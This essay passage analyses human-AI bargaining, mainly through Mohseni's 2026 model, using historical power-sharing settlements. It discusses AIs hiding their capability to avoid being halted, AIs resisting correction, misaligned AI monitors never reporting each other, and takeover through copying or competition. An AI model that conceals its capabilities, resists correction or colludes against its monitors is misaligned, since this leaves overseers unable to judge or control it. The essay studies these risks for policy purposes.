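*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how long this need might last. Mohseni compares a deal with life before AI, whereas most bargaining models compare it with war. People might accept a peaceful deal because refusing would be worse, and still end up poorer than before they built AI. Zimbabwe's opposition was in a similar position when it shared a government with a party that controlled the army.

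In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI with no concern for people will give them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to keep working and to be as well off as before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output alone, it can give them up to 30 percent and still gain, so a good deal is possible. If it could produce more than 90 percent alone, no such deal exists.

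The AI's dependence on people matters here, and its capability matters only if it changes that dependence. A very capable AI that needed people to make its chips could be safer than a weaker one that needed nobody.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with enough bargaining power can offer them just enough to keep them working, or just what they would have if negotiations failed. Competition between AIs would raise the price of human help, but never above what that help is worth.

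People can also protect themselves by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy 15 percent of the output of an AI that didn't need them, it would leave them up to 15 percent of the resources to avoid this. If its output grew tenfold and they could still destroy only the same amount, they could get at most 1.5 percent. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar problem between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*: a financial penalty that would be severe for a government today might seem trivial after AI had brought massive economic growth.

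Mohseni also models humanity's option to act preventively by halting the development of more capable AI. People may halt it even when both sides would gain from continuing, because they expect worse terms later. In one worked example, they made this wasteful choice under 65 percent of the future conditions tested when the AI had no concern for them. The figure rose to 86 percent with a moderately well-aligned AI, because a better first deal gave people more to lose.

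These wasteful halts would disappear if the AI could commit itself in advance to a later share. But a commitment device has to bind an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it. If people wait to build one, the AI will have more bargaining power when they negotiate the terms. Mohseni therefore advises building these devices while people still have leverage. South Sudan's 2018 agreement shows the danger of waiting, since the stronger side undermined the merging of the armies before it was complete.

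### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once the AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it, people's share depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni calls this the AI's alignment, α. When α is 0, the AI pursues only its own goal, and when α is 1, it values only human welfare.

Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Let x be the share people need to be as well off as before AI, and b the value of that standard of living, which is 0.632 in the model. Leaving people their share costs the AI κx of its own goal and gives them b. The AI gains from doing this only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so its alignment has to be above

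κx / (κx + b).

Suppose people need a tenth of all resources (x = 0.1). At a capability of 100, giving up this share sets the AI's goal back by 10 units and adds only 0.632 to people's welfare, so the AI would have to put a very high weight on their welfare to do it. The last column of the table shows what happens if people become ten times better at using resources whenever the AI's capability rises tenfold, so that x falls to 0.01 and then 0.001.

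| AI capability (κ) | Alignment needed if x stays at 0.1 | Alignment needed if x shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Mohseni accepts that rising human productivity could stop the requirement from approaching 1. But technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

The formula also assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, so that more capability always makes an extra unit of resources more valuable to it. Mohseni solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of conditions. About 42 percent of them required alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the goal grew with capability, compared with none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

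The individual figures also depend on the units used to compare human welfare with the AI's goal, so a developer can't test a system, find an alignment of 0.94 and conclude that people are safe at a capability of 100. The upward trend is more useful, and it depends on the two assumptions about appetite and productivity.

### Would an AI that needs nobody leave people alone?

In a 2024 post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who care only about consumption would take few resources, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have. If Barnett is right, most of the historical cases are too pessimistic a guide to AI. Rwanda's hardliners and the Tutsi officers in Burundi were fighting over governments and armies that both sides wanted, while an AI might want things that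 people hardly use.

Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But it could harm people without attacking them, perhaps by outbidding them for land and energy. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though people had no conflict with the animals.

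People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. Even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to resist correction, and Mohseni finds that the more effective the oversight is, the more aligned an AI must be to accept it. Barnett's argument is therefore more reassuring about survival than about control.

### Is the shift too large and too fast?

The Christian share of Lebanon's population fell by roughly 14 percentage points over more than 40 years. AI is changing much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of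 the measure, which would still be an eightfold increase each year.

An AI's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into a better chance of winning a conflict. Still, the historical cases are probably too optimistic a guide to the speed of change, because slow shifts gave leaders decades to adjust their terms. Goldstein also warns that some abilities may appear suddenly as developers train larger models. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, sudden jumps in strength are the changes most likely to cause war.

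But developers can limit this shift by training smaller systems or by stopping, while Lebanon's leaders had no comparable way to limit a community's population growth. Chadefaux's argument that a rising party can agree to rise less therefore fits AI better than it fits population growth. Competing companies and governments would have to agree to the limit while they still controlled the training.

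### What happens when one side can copy itself?

Every self-adjusting rule based on population assumes that no group can suddenly multiply. But an AI can be copied like any other computer file, and Salib and Goldstein warn that AIs could soon outnumber people many times over if copying is unrestricted.

Suppose a 100-seat assembly divided its seats between humans and AIs in proportion to their numbers. With 8 billion people and 8 billion AI copies, each side would get 50 seats. If the AIs then made another 64 billion copies, they would get 90. Nigeria's states could inflate their census figures on paper, but AIs could actually create the extra members. Making AIs citizens with one vote each, which would fit Goldstein's suggestion of democratic participation, would have the same weakness.

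Experience with censuses and elections therefore gives too hopeful a picture of AI. A rule could be based on something else, such as computing power, but one copy may use the same amount far more effectively than another. It is also unclear whether a thousand identical copies count as one member of a group or a thousand.

### Can anyone measure the AI's strength?

Even without a census, Lebanese politicians could estimate each community's size from the electoral rolls. AI capability is harder to judge. Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. By May 2026, METR considered its own measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

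An AI may also have a reason to hide its strength. Mohseni models a world where highly capable AIs are not too common and people would halt any AI they knew to be one. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and a test has a 40 percent chance of detecting concealment, the AI hides its capability whenever hiding lowers its payoff by less than 6. A well-aligned AI hides too, because it would also be halted. The rule meant to protect people therefore prevents them from learning from the test which AIs are dangerous.

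Developers have some advantages over a government facing a rebel army. They can run the same model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, though they still understand those workings poorly. On balance, the historical cases give too hopeful a picture here, because a rebel leader could hide weapons but could not easily hide most of an army.

### Who would enforce the settlement?

Bosnia's settlement relied on NATO troops and Lebanon's on Syrian troops, and both NATO and Syria were much stronger than the local parties. No outside state could be stronger than humanity and a superintelligent AI together, so cases that relied on foreign troops are too hopeful a guide to a settlement between the two.

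Mohseni argues that using another AI as guarantor only moves the problem, because people would then depend on how much that AI cared about them. Syria enforced Lebanon's peace and ended up controlling its politics. If the constraint is built into the first AI instead, it is a form of alignment.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a different kind of protection, a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. The loss would hurt the AI more than people, who can do most ordinary computing without such chips. The system needs no guarantor, but it works only while the AI needs new chips and can't disable it.

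### Would the AIs act together?

Treating AIs as one party may make the historical comparison too gloomy. Zimbabwe's opposition and South Sudan's rebels were weaker because they split, and AIs with different goals might also fail to unite. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways so that they find it harder to coordinate. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes legal personhood and property rights for AIs, and argues that they would value this arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other.

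Divided AIs would also be harder to bargain with. An agreement with one AI may not bind another, just as Lebanon's Sunni leaders could not bind the Palestinian guerrillas, so any settlement could be less reliable. Division could still make an organised takeover less likely, although copies of the same model may act together anyway.

Humanity isn't one party either. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control the chips and other inputs that the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay as well off as before AI until it can produce 92 percent of its output alone. For everyone else to stay as well off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent. This gap depends on the assumption that the elite starts with more bargaining power and less to lose from conflict. People outside the elite could then lose badly from an arrangement that humanity's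 negotiators had good reason to accept.

### Can people choose the other side's values?

Developers have some influence over what an AI will value, which is the best reason to think the historical cases are too pessimistic a guide. No Greek Cypriot leader could decide what the next generation of Turkish Cypriots would want. If developers could make an AI care enough about people, it would treat them well even after they had lost all leverage over it.

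But their influence is only partial. Training may teach an AI to pursue something measurable, such as favourable ratings, instead of human welfare. In Mohseni's model, an AI with an apparent alignment of 0.9 that cares about a measure only half tied to human welfare behaves like one with an alignment of about 0.82.

Values can also change. Patell and Guest note that a government's promise may lose credibility because its leaders change, or because power changes what they want. An AI's promise may lose credibility in the same way if the AI is retrained or replaced by a successor.

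Competition between AIs may also favor the wrong values. Suppose well-aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and those that keep more spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30 percent of their resources, misaligned AIs lose 15 percent on average. That is more than the 10 percent aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If the monitors catch only a quarter, the average loss falls to 7.5 percent and misaligned AIs take over.

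The monitors may themselves be AIs. If misaligned AIs never report each other, monitoring weakens as they spread. In the example with the 15 percent penalty, misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than a third of the AI population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.
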